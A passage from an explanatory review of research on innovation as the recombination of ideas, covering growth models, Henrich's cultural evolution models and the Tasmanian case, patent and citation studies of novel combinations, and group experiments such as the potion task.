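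AI that predicts good combinations raises θ. But Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls back to zero as knowledge accumulates, because the number of combinations eventually becomes too large for any method of prediction. Better prediction therefore raises growth for a time but not in the long run. AI that helps researchers find existing knowledge raises φ, which increases the long-run growth rate. With the number of researchers growing at 1 per cent a year and no duplication of effort, increasing φ from 0.5 to 0.6 would raise long-run growth from 2 to 2.5 per cent a year.

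If θ stayed at any positive value, growth would eventually accelerate without limit. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they find their assumption appealing because it avoids such an outcome, which would break "any reasonable growth model". We therefore can't use the model to predict whether AI will cause an explosion of discovery, because they assumed from the start that it won't.

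*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* defends the assumption by counting possible combinations. The American patent office has more than 150,000 detailed categories of technology, and the number of ways to combine them has over 45,000 digits. But the count does not settle the matter, because some combinations can be judged without testing them. A chemist who learns that one molecule is toxic, for example, can guess that similar molecules are too. Such predictions work to the extent that similar combinations have similar values. In Jones's model each recipe's value is independent of all the others, so neither a person nor an AI could learn anything about the next recipe from a million earlier results. Real technologies must lie somewhere between these cases, and how far θ can rise depends on where.

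### Who holds the ideas

These models mostly leave out who knows which ideas and who talks to whom. Weitzman treats two ideas as available to combine as soon as both exist, and in Jones's model everyone has the same set of known recipes. Under these assumptions, the two ideas behind the maser could be combined as soon as both were published, even though they were known to people in different professions.

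Suppose two groups that never meet have 100 different ideas each. Separately they can form 9,900 pairs, but together they could form 19,900. If researchers can test every pair, introducing the groups doubles what they can try. Once Weitzman's limit on testing applies, contact adds nothing unless pairs that cross the boundary are better than the rest. In Jones's model, by contrast, the separate groups have a total of 2^101 recipes and the combined group has 2^200, so with an exponential tail contact nearly doubles the quality of the best recipe. The value of contact therefore depends on whether ideas or the means to test them are scarce, and on whether testing is free.

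Agrawal and colleagues partly account for contact in an extended version of their model, where a team can form only if its organiser has a relationship with every member. With 50 researchers and a 10 per cent chance of a relationship between any two, the average team has between four and five members. With a 20 per cent chance, it has about eight. If θ is zero, teamwork makes no difference to the total number of discoveries. If θ is 0.05 and two researchers each have 100 ideas that the other lacks, they make about 16 times as many discoveries together as they would in total apart. But every relationship is equally likely, so the model leaves out professions, rival laboratories and distant countries.

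Such divisions may matter a lot. Buera, Kornejew and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation and Development over the (Very) Long Run*, used language models to extract the dates and places of innovations from Wikipedia articles. They found that innovation has been far more concentrated than population or output. For much of history, one continent or a few countries produced more than half of it. Wikipedia probably covers some parts of the world better than others, which would exaggerate the concentration. But innovations per person also differ widely among advanced economies, where people have access to much the same published knowledge.

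## Cultural evolution models of the collective brain, 2004 to 2016

For most of history, a technique survived only if somebody taught it to somebody else, and the learner might get it wrong. Economists' growth models assume that ideas are never lost, which is reasonable for a society with libraries. The anthropologist Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, asked how many people must learn from one another for their skills to improve when techniques can be lost or learned incorrectly.

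### Copying the best person

Henrich's model follows one skill, such as making fishing nets. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Copying is hard, so most learners end up worse than their teacher, but a few do better through a lucky mistake or experiment. The best learner becomes the next generation's teacher.

The typical learner falls short of the teacher by an amount α, which is large when transmission fidelity is low. The learners' results follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, and β measures how widely they spread.

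In this distribution, we can expect the best of N people to be β × ln N above the average. Learners gain that much by copying the best person instead of an average one. On average they also lose α − 0.577β in the copying, since the long upper tail pulls the average a little above the typical result. Putting the gain and the loss together gives

change in average skill per generation = −α + β × (0.577 + ln N)

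Skill neither improves nor decays when this is zero, which happens at

critical population = e^(α/β − 0.577)

The table shows what this means for skills of different difficulty, with β set at 1.

| Typical shortfall, α | Critical population | Change with 4,000 learners | Change with 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83 | +3.9 | +2.5 |
| 7 | 616 | +1.9 | +0.5 |
| 8 | 1,674 | +0.9 | −0.5 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.1 | −1.5 |

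When α is 8, only about one learner in 3,000 surpasses the teacher. The chance that at least one person does so in a given generation is about 74 per cent in a population of 4,000, but less than 30 per cent in a population of 1,000. In the smaller population, each teacher is usually worse than the last, so the skill decays even though nobody has become less able.

A genius can't do much to stop this decline. If someone in the smaller population raised the skill by 5, the next generation would fall short of that person, and the population would lose the gain in about ten generations. Henrich points out that people could reinvent a skill repeatedly without leaving any trace for archaeologists.

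Population has a weaker effect in this model than in Kremer's. Doubling the population doubles the rate of progress in Kremer's model, but here it adds only 0.69β to the change per generation. With 1,000 learners, raising β by 10 per cent would help as much as doubling the population.

The formula also lets a skill improve or decay forever, which is unrealistic, because a skill probably becomes harder to copy as it becomes more complex. Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues (2022), in *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain*, describe a later model by Alex Mesoudi in which learning costs vary and the benefit of a larger population levels off. As an illustration, if α rises in proportion to skill, skill settles at a level proportional to 0.577 + ln N. This quantity is 7.5 for 1,000 learners and 14.4 for a million, so a population a thousand times as large supports only about twice the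 skill. The figures match those for the best of N recipes in Jones's exponential case, because here too progress depends on the best of N random draws.

Children in small societies may learn mostly from their parents rather than from the most skilled person available. Estimates of how much people learn from their parents range from 5 to 80 per cent. Henrich calculates that learning from parents slows any change in skill but does not change the critical population. But his formula assumes that children learn from their parents without loss. If children also fall short of their parents, only those who copy the most skilled person keep the skill from decaying. The critical population is then about four times as large when a quarter of children copy that person.

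### Tasmania

People walked to Tasmania about 34,000 years ago, and rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, about 4,000 people lived there and had a toolkit of about 24 items. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and sewn bark canoes.

The Tasmanians' ancestors had made some of the missing tools. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappeared about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones disappeared from sites across the island around the same time, and Tasmanians later reacted with disgust when Europeans offered them fish.

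To estimate N, Henrich started from the 4,000 inhabitants, left out children, and assumed that men and women learned different skills. This gave him about 1,000 learners for each skill, or 800 without the elderly. Before the seas rose, the islanders could have learned from people all over southern Australia. A fall in N from several thousand to 1,000 should make the hardest skills decay while easier ones keep improving, though more slowly. Stone tools did get finer during the millennia when bone tools disappeared, which a general decline does not easily explain. But Henrich did not measure α or β for any tool, so the model's predictions about which skills should have disappeared are partly guesses.

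Another possible explanation is that the Tasmanians gave up tools that were not worth making in their climate. Henrich argues against this by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who lived somewhere colder and also depended on seals, birds and shellfish. The Fuegians had bows, nets, barbed spears and sewn capes, and making a bone-tipped arrow took them 14 steps and seven tools. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and kept in contact with larger groups to the north. The Tiwi, who lived on two islands off tropical Australia, tied with the Tasmanians for the simplest food-getting tools among 23 foraging groups. They numbered about 5,500 but had little contact with the mainland.

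Archaeologists disagree about what Tasmanians lost. Everett Bassett suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Henrich replied that seal bones continue in the record after fish bones stop, and that his argument does not depend on fishing. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* summarises a more serious challenge from a review of the archaeological record. According to the review, Tasmanians did lose some simple bone tools, but they then made more complex things, including stone tools, clothes and canoes. The disagreement is partly about what counts as complex, since Henrich describes the same canoes as crude rafts that women had to pull through cold water as they swam.

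### Geniuses and butterflies

Henrich's chapter *Why societies vary in their rates of innovation*, written in 2009, gives a second model, which describes how far one invention spreads. In it, each person makes the invention with probability ε, and anyone who doesn't can try to learn it from k friends. Let q be the chance of learning it from a friend who has it, and p the share of the population that ends up with it.

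A person misses out only by failing to invent it and also failing to learn it from every friend. Each friend has the invention with probability p, so the chance of learning it from any one of them is q × p. Therefore

p = 1 − (1 − ε) × (1 − q × p)^k

In his 2015 book *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich illustrates the idea with two imaginary tribes, the Geniuses and the Butterflies. Each Genius has one friend and comes up with a given invention with probability 0.1. Each Butterfly has ten friends and comes up with it with probability 0.001. In both tribes, someone whose friend has the invention learns it from that friend half the time.

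For the geniuses, the equation is p = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − 0.5p), or p = 0.1 + 0.45p. So 0.55p = 0.1, and p is about 18 per cent. The butterflies' equation has a tenth power in it, but we can solve it one generation at a time. Suppose only inventors have the invention in the first generation, and each later generation learns from the one before:

| Generation | Geniuses with the invention | Butterflies with the invention |
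|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 14.5% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 16.5% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 17.4% | 14% |
| 5 | 17.8% | 52% |
| 6 | 18.0% | 95% |
| 7 | 18.1% | 99.8% |
| Eventually | 18.2% | 99.9% |

While the invention is rare, each genius who has it passes it on to an average of 0.5 people, and each butterfly to 5. An invention can spread from a few inventors only if this number is above 1, as it is for the butterflies but not the geniuses. Small changes to the example would alter the result a great deal. If the geniuses had three friends each, 81 per cent of them would have the invention.

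If the geniuses always learn what a friend knows, one friend each is enough for the invention to reach all of them. In that case q is 1 and the equation becomes p = 1 − 0.9 × (1 − p), whose only solution is p = 1. One friend each would also be enough for the butterflies, but the invention would spread much more slowly. After ten generations, 65 per cent of the geniuses would have it, compared with 1 per cent of the butterflies.

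This works only because a "friend" in the model is a random member of the previous generation, so everyone's chain of teachers eventually leads back to an inventor. If the geniuses lived in closed pairs and learned only from each other, only 19 per cent of them would have the invention, even if they learned perfectly. How far an invention spreads therefore depends both on how many friends people have and on whether those friendships connect them to the rest of the population.

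The example also assumes a population so large that somebody is sure to make the invention. In a tribe of 100 butterflies, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody makes it in a given generation, whereas 100 geniuses would almost certainly make it. Henrich mentions this condition, which matters most for the hardest inventions. If an ordinary person had a one in ten billion chance of making an invention, friendships could not spread it until somebody made it, and a population 100 times as inventive would on average make it in a hundredth of the time. The model is therefore better evidence about how inventions spread than about how people make them.

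Henrich thinks people rarely work out hard skills alone. In 1860 Robert Burke led a well-equipped expedition across Australia. When food ran out, he and William Wills ate bread made from the spores of nardoo, a fern they had seen Aboriginal people use. Nardoo is toxic unless prepared in a particular way, which the explorers never worked out, and both men died. A third man, John King, survived because a local group took him in. Their fate suggests that intelligent adults can't quickly replace generations of accumulated knowledge, though starving men are not a fair test of what people could invent with enough time and food.

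Useful discoveries can also fail to spread. In 1601 James Lancaster's crew stayed healthy on a ship that carried lemon juice, while 110 of the 278 men on his other ships died of scurvy. The Royal Navy did not adopt the remedy until 1795. English sailors were hardly isolated, so a low q, rather than a shortage of contacts, seems to have caused the delay.

### Contact, fidelity and variance

In their 2016 paper, Muthukrishna and Henrich used the earlier model to explain why some societies innovate more than others. They combined its three quantities with the three sources of new ideas they had identified: luck, recombination and incremental improvement. N became "sociality", the number of people and how much contact they have. A low α became high transmission fidelity, which people can improve through teaching, writing or a simpler way of doing the task. They renamed β transmission variance,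 and argued that societies that tolerate unusual behaviour have more of it. Across 68 countries, those with more varied values and beliefs also innovate more, though wealth or education might explain both.

Henrich's 2004 equation models luck and small improvements well, but it doesn't include learners combining two skills. Recombination would require learners to take something from each of several teachers, and the number of possible pairs of skills would grow faster than the number of skills. The weak, logarithmic effect of population in the equation may therefore not apply to recombination. Muthukrishna and Henrich rely on other models and on experiments to make their case about recombination, and they admit that they have to use historical examples because they lack a systematic sample of innovations.

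The three influences can work against one another. Perfect copying is ideal for the geniuses and butterflies because it spreads an invention to everyone, but in the 2004 model it makes α and β both zero, so the skill never improves. More contact gives people more to combine, but it can lead them all to copy the same successful person and lose the alternatives. Muthukrishna and Henrich infer that there is an ideal amount of contact, and they think modern societies are still below it because real social networks are much sparser than the ones in experiments. Researchers have also run laboratory tests of partial connectivity, in which groups work apart and exchange ideas only some of the time. This might preserve variety while still letting people combine ideas from different groups.

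People also have reasons to hide what they know. Everyone gains if all share their ideas, but each person does best by learning from others and keeping quiet. Apprenticeship partly solves this, since a master teaches in return for labour. But a master takes few apprentices and may make them swear to keep his secrets. Henrich found that Mapuche farmers in southern Chile hid their successes because they believed envy causes illness and bad luck. With such customs, even a large population may have a small N, the number of people who learn from one another. This is one possible reason why populous countries have sometimes stagnated.

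### The dispute over toolkits

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), by Michelle Kline and Rob Boyd, is the best-known test of the population claim in small societies. Kline and Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten island societies around the time of early European contact, and found that islands with small populations had simpler equipment. The number of tool types ranged from 13 on Malekula to 71 in Hawaii. They also counted the tools' working parts. The writer Matt Ridley explains that a stick for prying clams off a reef counted as one part, while a crab trap with a baited lever counted as 16.

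Ten societies are a small sample, and the direction of cause is uncertain. Better fishing gear feeds more people. If technology raises population this way, as it does in Kremer's model, we should expect the same correlation even if population had no effect on invention. Larger islands may also offer more kinds of fishing.

The anthropologist Dwight Read objected in *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* that neither the Tasmanian nor the Oceanic data support Henrich's model. The main rival to that model, the risk hypothesis, holds that people make specialised tools with many parts when a failed hunt or harvest would be especially dangerous. *Cultural complexity and complexity evolution* (2020) claims that all the data on hunter-gatherers favour this hypothesis, and that Henrich's model requires implausibly high levels of skill. The second claim has some force, because in his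 distribution the best of 1,000 people is about 5.4 standard deviations above average, compared with about 3.2 for a normally distributed trait such as height. Henrich and others have found the same general pattern with other distributions, but adding people helps less when the upper tail is thinner.

Results from larger samples depend on how people got their food. Collard and colleagues found that environmental risk predicted the complexity of toolkits among North American hunter-gatherers, according to *Tool use as adaptation*. But in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, which covers 40 groups of small-scale farmers and herders, population size accounted for 27 per cent of the variation in the number of tools and 39 per cent in their total number of parts, and the risk of food shortage added no explanatory power.

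Kline and Boyd replied to the negative results then available by arguing that those studies covered groups on continents and had no data on contact between them. The studies therefore did not measure N, which is the number of people who learn from one another, not the size of a tribe. This is a fair point, since hunter-gatherers on a continent can learn from neighbouring groups. But it also makes the theory hard to refute, because one can blame any failed prediction on unmeasured contact. Even in Oceania, Kline and Boyd could only rate contact as high or low.

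In 2016 a group of archaeologists extended the criticism to other changes that writers had attributed to population, such as the appearance of more elaborate tools and art in the Upper Palaeolithic, and concluded that such explanations deserve little confidence. Henrich and several colleagues replied that the critics had ignored evidence from languages and modern rates of innovation. For example, Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a study of Polynesian languages in which those with more speakers were more likely to gain words and less likely to lose them. This supports the idea that small populations forget more, but it is weaker evidence about technology, since a new word doesn't have to work better than an old one.

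The evidence that population size affects toolkits is moderately good for islanders and farmers and poor for hunter-gatherers. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact on links between population size and cultural complexity*, published in 2023, lists several ways such an effect could arise. Larger groups have more inventors and are less likely to forget a tool, and contact between groups lets people combine what each group has. A count of tools can't distinguish between these explanations, so even a strong correlation would not show that recombination is responsible.

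### Diversity and the cost of communication

No single person can learn everything a large society knows, so people specialise. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues modelled the consequences. If each person can acquire only 12 units of skill across four fields, they can reach level 12 in one or level 3 in all four. A group of specialists knows more in total, but people in different fields share no skills and find it hard to work together. In a simulation where people could connect only with others who shared some of their skills, larger populations had more skill but worse coordination. When each person learned more fields, the population had less skill but better coordination.

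The paradox of diversity, as Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call it, is that people who know different things have more to combine but find it harder to understand one another or agree on what they want. The maser is a good example, since its two parts belonged to different professions and it was invented late.

Studies of real teams give mixed results. One review found that teams were more innovative if their members had different educational and occupational backgrounds. Another analysis found that differences in personality, values and attitudes helped creativity, while differences in nationality or ethnicity had no effect or a negative one. In a forecasting contest, diversity improved the performance of large teams but harmed that of small ones. Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer isolated the effect of communication difficulties more clearly in an experiment where small groups developed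 their own shorthand for a task. When two groups merged, the differences in language reduced their performance.

Much of the other evidence is correlational, and successful firms may simply attract a wider range of people. The model also doesn't show how much specialisation would be best for a particular society, because it measures skill and coordination separately and includes no measure of how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

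## Patent and citation tests of recombination, 2001 to 2025

Patents and scientific papers show more about where new ideas come from than counts of tools do, because patent offices label inventions by the technologies they involve and scientists cite earlier work. Since about 2000, researchers have used these records to test the recombination claim on millions of cases.

One objection to the claim that invention is recombination is that it predicts nothing if any invention counts as a combination. More data alone can't answer this objection. In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process*, Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues (2014) accept that without countable units of technology, combination remains "more a metaphor than a model". They therefore use units that others defined for another purpose.

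### How to count a combination

In patent studies, the parts being combined are the technology codes that the US Patent Office used to sort inventions. Each code consisted of a broad class and a narrower subclass. Code 505/160, for example, covered superconductors that work above 30 kelvin and are used for measuring or testing. There were 474 classes and about 161,000 codes. Researchers usually call a combination new if no earlier patent had exactly the same set of codes.

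For papers, the parts are the journals in the reference list. The usual measure compares how often scientists cite two journals together with how often they would by chance:

z = (observed − expected) / σ

The observed number is how many times that year's papers cite the pair. The expected number is the average count after a computer repeatedly shuffles the citations among papers, and σ is the spread of those counts. *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi, 2013) gives an example from 1980. The chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a z of 21.55 with *Experientia*, so scientists cited the two together far more often than chance would predict. Its z with *Life Sciences* was −17.67, which makes that pair unusual because scientists cited it far less often than chance would predict.

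A reference list shows how authors present an idea, which may differ from how they reached it. As Uzzi points out, Newton set out his laws of gravitation in conventional geometry, although calculus had helped him develop them. Patent codes are also an incomplete record, since they cover only the parts that bear on an invention's novelty.

### New parts and new combinations

Youn and colleagues applied the codes to American patents from 1790 to 2010. They counted patents, codes and distinct sets of codes. For instance, five patents with the codes A, AB, AB, CDE and E have five codes but four distinct sets.

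Until about 1870, the numbers of patents, technology codes and distinct sets of codes grew together. In the early decades, almost every patent introduced a technology the patent office had not recorded before. After 1870, new codes became much rarer, but new sets of codes kept pace with patents. Over the whole period, about 60 per cent of patents introduced a new set of codes, and the rest reused an old one. Patents with only one code fell from nearly half of the total in the nineteenth century to about 12 per cent.

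Inventors have therefore worked mostly with existing kinds of parts since the late nineteenth century. The same measure gives a different result for the decades before that, so this finding is not true by definition. But the Patent Office's methods may exaggerate the change. Whenever the office created a technology code, it also added that code to every earlier patent that fitted. So a technology that nobody considered distinct until 1950 could appear in the records from 1860, while a very recent one might not have a code yet.

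The 40 per cent of patents that repeat an earlier combination are more informative than the 60 per cent that introduce a new one. With 161,000 codes there are about 13 billion possible pairs, so inventors who chose parts at random would almost never repeat a combination. Youn and colleagues conclude that inventors repeatedly return to combinations people have used before, rather than searching at random.

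### Industrial laboratories and the surge of 1920 to 1950

Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024), in *Inventing Modern Invention*, used the 474 broad classes instead of the detailed codes and found that only 5.4 per cent of patents between 1856 and 1945 contained a new combination. How common new combinations appear depends on how finely researchers divide technology, just as the number of multiples depends on how broadly they describe an invention. Changes over time are more meaningful, provided the divisions stay the same.

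The share of patents with new combinations of classes declined in the late nineteenth century, rose rapidly between about 1920 and 1950, and then declined again. The rise occurred in all six broad sectors that Hartog and colleagues examined, from chemistry to machinery, so a breakthrough in one field does not explain it.

To look for a cause, Hartog and colleagues linked 1.6 million patents to census records and to surveys of industrial research laboratories, which are company departments with permanent research staff and equipment. Nineteenth-century inventors who patented together were often relatives, judging by their surnames. From the 1920s teams increasingly worked in companies, and by the 1940s firms with laboratories produced over 40 per cent of team patents. A shorter paper by Hartog and colleagues, also called *Inventing modern invention*, counts almost 15,000 firms that patented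 between 1940 and 1945. The 1,172 with laboratories produced a quarter of all American patents.

Teams in these firms were 3.3 percentage points more likely to patent a new combination than lone inventors who had no firm and were not engineers, a large difference given the average of 5.4 per cent. Teams outside firms did no better than these lone inventors, so teamwork alone was not enough.

Laboratories succeeded with fairly uniform teams rather than mixes of people from different trades. A typical nineteenth-century pair was a machinist and a factory operative. Between 1920 and 1945, an electrical and a mechanical engineer were a more likely pair. Team members also grew closer in age and occupation as new combinations became more common. This fits Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' argument that people work together more easily when they share some skills.

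Hartog and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Firms with laboratories may have hired more capable inventors, or worked in fields where more combinations remained untried. Controlling for sector and year reduces the estimated effect of teams by about a third. The advantage of company teams also shrank after 1945, and by the last quarter of the century these teams were less likely than independent ones to patent new combinations of classes. Hartog and colleagues suggest that teams had become too large to coordinate well. If so, the value of bringing inventors together depends heavily on how an organisation does it.

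### Whether unusual combinations are more valuable

Fleming (2001), in *Recombinant Uncertainty in Technological Search*, used citations from later patents to measure how useful inventions were. Inventions that used unfamiliar parts or combinations were less useful on average, but their usefulness varied more, so they included more failures and more breakthroughs.

Unfamiliar inventions can be worth trying even if they are less useful on average, provided people are free to discard the failures. Suppose familiar inventions have an average usefulness of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, while unfamiliar ones have an average of 8 with a standard deviation of 4. If both are normally distributed, the best of a thousand familiar inventions scores about 16 and the best of a thousand unfamiliar ones about 20.

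Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Can Recombination Displace Dominant Scientific Ideas?*, object to evidence of this type because variation tends to increase with the average in many kinds of data. The objection is reasonable for studies in which both rose, but it can't explain Fleming's result, in which the average fell. One of Fleming's findings did go against the theory, however. He had expected the reuse of familiar parts to make results more predictable, but with enough reuse they became less predictable.

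Uzzi's study covers 17.9 million papers. It describes each paper by the median z-score of its journal pairs and by their 10th-percentile z-score, which is low if some of the pairs are unusual. Most papers are very conventional. In the 1990s fewer than 3 per cent had a median below zero, although about 41 per cent had a 10th percentile below zero. Uzzi then counted "hits", the 5 per cent of papers most cited within eight years.

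| Median pair | 10th-percentile pair | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half | Unusual (z below 0) | 9.11 |
| More conventional half | Not unusual | 5.82 |
| Less conventional half | Unusual (z below 0) | 5.33 |
| Less conventional half | Not unusual | 2.05 |

The most successful papers added a few unusual pairs to a conventional base. Papers more conventional than about 85 to 95 per cent of the rest were cited most, and the pattern held across decades and fields. Teams of three or more included unusual pairs in 49.7 per cent of their papers, compared with 36.1 per cent for single authors.

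This is good evidence that moderate novelty is associated with more citations, but weaker evidence that it produces better ideas. A paper that links two fields has two groups of potential readers, so it might attract more citations even if it were no more original.

### Breakthroughs from nearby ideas

Some studies that measured originality more directly found little or no benefit from distant combinations. Li and colleagues summarise two. In 2015 Sarah Kaplan and Keyvan Vakili analysed the wording of 2,384 American nanotechnology patents to find those that had opened new topics. The patents that did so came more often from local search, in which inventors look for ideas within their own field, than from distant or varied combinations. In 2020 Fontana and colleagues tested two measures of novelty, the unusual journal pairs that Uzzi used and first-time combinations of knowledge, on 230,000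 physics papers published between 1985 and 2005. Both measures identified interdisciplinary papers well, but neither was strongly linked to recognised breakthroughs such as Nobel-winning papers.

Nobel papers are few, and a physics prize may favour work that physicists recognise as their own. But neither limitation applies to the nanotechnology study, which is serious evidence against the view that breakthroughs come mainly from joining distant fields.

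Li and colleagues made a much larger test with 41 million papers from 1965 to 2024. They measured how far each paper displaced earlier work, using the disruption index, which other researchers have used to look for multiples:

D = (N_i − N_j) / (N_i + N_j + N_k)

N_i is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, N_j is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references, and N_k is the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 120, D is (60 − 20)/(60 + 20 + 120), or 0.2. Watson and Crick's paper on the double helix scores 0.96, since later papers cited it without citing the work it had drawn on. The 2001 draft of the human genome scores −0.005.

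Papers that cited more unusual pairs of journals had lower disruption scores. This held across disciplines, periods and team sizes, and also when Li and colleagues used language models to measure the distance between the fields in a reference list. They conclude that distant combinations mostly extend dominant ideas, and that breakthroughs replace an idea with a better answer to the same question.

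However, the index may be biased against combinations. Li and colleagues describe GPS as combining general relativity with satellite radio navigation. GPS made neither obsolete, so later authors who cite it have good reason to cite its sources too, which lowers D. A low score would show that GPS did not displace relativity, but it would not show that GPS was unimportant.

They also compared 3,382 papers with their preprints. When the published version cited more unusual sources, its D tended to be lower. This rules out differences between scientists as the explanation, but the authors already had their idea when they wrote the preprint, so references added later aren't evidence of where it came from. Published versions may also have longer reference lists (one grew from 18 references to 33), which would give later authors more chances to cite the paper together with one of its sources.

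The results also depend on the measure of atypicality. Two of the three researchers had contributed to earlier work that scored papers by their median pair instead of their most unusual pairs, and that work linked atypical papers to late recognition and eventual disruption.

Li and colleagues' main example of local search is Alan Turing's paper on computable numbers, a founding work of computer science. Its seven references are all to mainstream mathematics and logic. But they also say that Turing replaced a symbolic description of computation with a mechanical one, and the idea of a machine did not come from a logic journal. Their second example is Barabási and Albert's model of networks, which drew mainly on conventional physics, though a broader search would have found the idea already in Herbert Simon's work.

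### Which versions of the claim survive

Li and colleagues accept that all creative thinking involves some recombination. Their evidence therefore bears on how far apart the combined parts should be. It does not affect the broader claim that every invention has older parts, which remains hard to refute but uninformative.

Patents since 1870 could have contradicted the claim that inventors mostly reuse existing kinds of parts, but they largely support it. Fleming's results also support the narrower prediction that unfamiliar combinations are riskier. The idea that the best inventions join the most distant parts has the least support, though some results favour it. Hartog and colleagues studied patents that another group had classed as breakthroughs because their wording was unlike earlier patents and like later ones. These were 84 per cent more likely than other patents to combine broad classes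 in a new way. Only about one patent in 20 does so, which implies that roughly one breakthrough in ten did, while the rest used combinations of classes that inventors had already tried.

None of these studies can measure how often a given kind of combination works, because most failed attempts never become patents or papers. If people who try distant combinations usually give up before they have anything to publish, the records make such combinations look safer than they are. A more convincing test would be to name a promising combination before anyone has tried it, as Swanson did with fish oil, and to count the failures as well as the successes.

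## Group experiments on size, connection and innovation, 2007 to 2026

In an experiment, researchers can record failed attempts as well as successful ones, and they decide in advance which combinations will work. They can also randomly assign people to large or small groups, so if the larger groups do better, it can't be because inventive people chose to join them.

### Group size and the loss of skills

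In 2013 Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier tested whether larger groups are better at keeping a difficult skill. Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools* describes how they put 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net. In each of 15 rounds, every player drew one of these tools on a computer, which calculated how much food it would catch. Nets could catch more but were harder to draw. After each round, players saw their teammates' scores and had 40 seconds to study the steps behind one teammate's design. According to Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures*, groups of 8 and 16 were best at still producing at least one accurate arrowhead and one accurate net in the last three rounds. Tool quality also rose with group size.

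Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and claimed that larger groups had actually done worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered with an estimate that a player on his own would have an 80 per cent chance of drawing an arrowhead in the final round. If players choose independently, the chance that nobody in a group of n draws a net is 0.8^n. This gives the following predictions:

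| Players per group | Number of groups | Groups expected to draw no nets | Groups that drew no nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 9.6 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 8 | 12 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 16 | 12 | 0.3 | 1 |

The fit is close, so larger groups kept the net mainly because they had more members and only one had to keep it. Individual players were somewhat more likely to draw nets in larger groups, but the difference could easily be chance. Derex rightly replies that in Henrich's model, group size works through the number of people and not through any change in their ability. But the result is evidence about how groups keep skills, which is only part of the population claim.

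Muthukrishna and colleagues varied the number of teachers in an experiment published in 2014. Participants with no experience of image-editing software tried to reproduce a picture, then passed on what they had learned to the next generation of participants. Over ten generations, performance improved steadily when participants could learn from five predecessors, but not when they could learn from only one. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the first generation to tie difficult climbing knots. Later generations lost the skill in both conditions, but more slowly when they had five teachers.

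In a 2010 experiment by Christine Caldwell and Ailsa Millen, however, people made paper aeroplanes after watching one, two or three others, and having more people to watch did not make the planes fly farther. This is possibly because a paper aeroplane is easy enough to copy from one person. The range of numbers was also narrow. By Henrich's formula, going from one teacher to three adds only 1.1β to the gain in skill, while going from two people to 16 adds 2.1β.

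Derex and Mesoudi, in *Cumulative cultural evolution within evolving population structures*, count five experiments from four research groups that support an effect of group size, and cite two studies against it. They point out that most of the supporting experiments let people learn from several others at once and combine what they saw, whereas learners in Henrich's model copy one person. The experiments therefore support the claim that larger groups do better, but give weaker support to Henrich's explanation of why.

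### Why full connection can hurt

In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman simulated 100 agents working on the same problem. Each solution was a string of 20 zeros and ones. Each digit's contribution to the solution's score depended on several other digits, so two good solutions could look completely different. In each round, an agent copied its most successful contact if that contact had a better solution. Otherwise, it changed one digit and kept the change if it raised the score.

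When every agent could see every other, the group improved quickly at first. But soon all 100 agents had the same solution, which no single change could improve, and progress stopped. When the agents stood in a line and could see only their neighbours, good solutions spread slowly, which gave other agents time to find better ones. This advantage holds only for hard problems. *Cultural adaptation is maximised when intelligent individuals rarely think for themselves* notes that fully connected populations solve easier problems more efficiently.

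Lazer and Friedman's agents copied whole solutions and never combined two, so the model provides little evidence about recombination. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) devised what researchers now call the potion task, in which players have to combine two separate lines of discovery.

### The potion task

Each player starts with the same six ingredients and has 72 trials to develop a remedy for a virtual virus. In each trial the player mixes three ingredients. Repeats are allowed and order doesn't matter, so there are 56 possible mixtures. Unknown to the players, the ingredients belong to two types, and each type has one ingredient worth 6, one worth 8 and one worth 10. The computer scores a mixture as

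score = (1 + 0.5α) × (S₁ + S₂ + S₃) / β

where S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the values of the three ingredients. Here α is 0, 1 or 2 if the mixture contains one, two or three different ingredients, and β is 1 if they are all of one type and 2 if the types are mixed. Three portions of a 10-point ingredient score 30. The three ingredients of one type together score 2 × 24, or 48, which is the maximum, while no mixture of the two types scores more than 28.

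Two of the 56 mixtures therefore score 48. One gives the player a new ingredient, A1, and the other gives B1. Each new ingredient is worth 15, and any mixture that includes it also earns a bonus of about 43 points, 90 per cent of the best earlier score. The best mixture using A1 yields A2, the best using A2 yields A3, and the B line works the same way. To get either A4 or B4, a player must mix A3 with B3.

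Derex and Boyd ran the task with 144 students in 24 groups of six. After each trial in the 12 fully connected groups, everyone saw what the other five had mixed, how it scored and whether it produced a new ingredient. Each of the 12 partially connected groups was divided into three pairs. For the first 36 trials, players saw only their partner's results. After that, one player at a time visited another pair for three trials and then returned.

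| Third-level ingredients found | Fully connected groups (of 12) | Partially connected groups (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 6 | 11 |
| B3 | 4 | 8 |
| Both | 0 | 7 |

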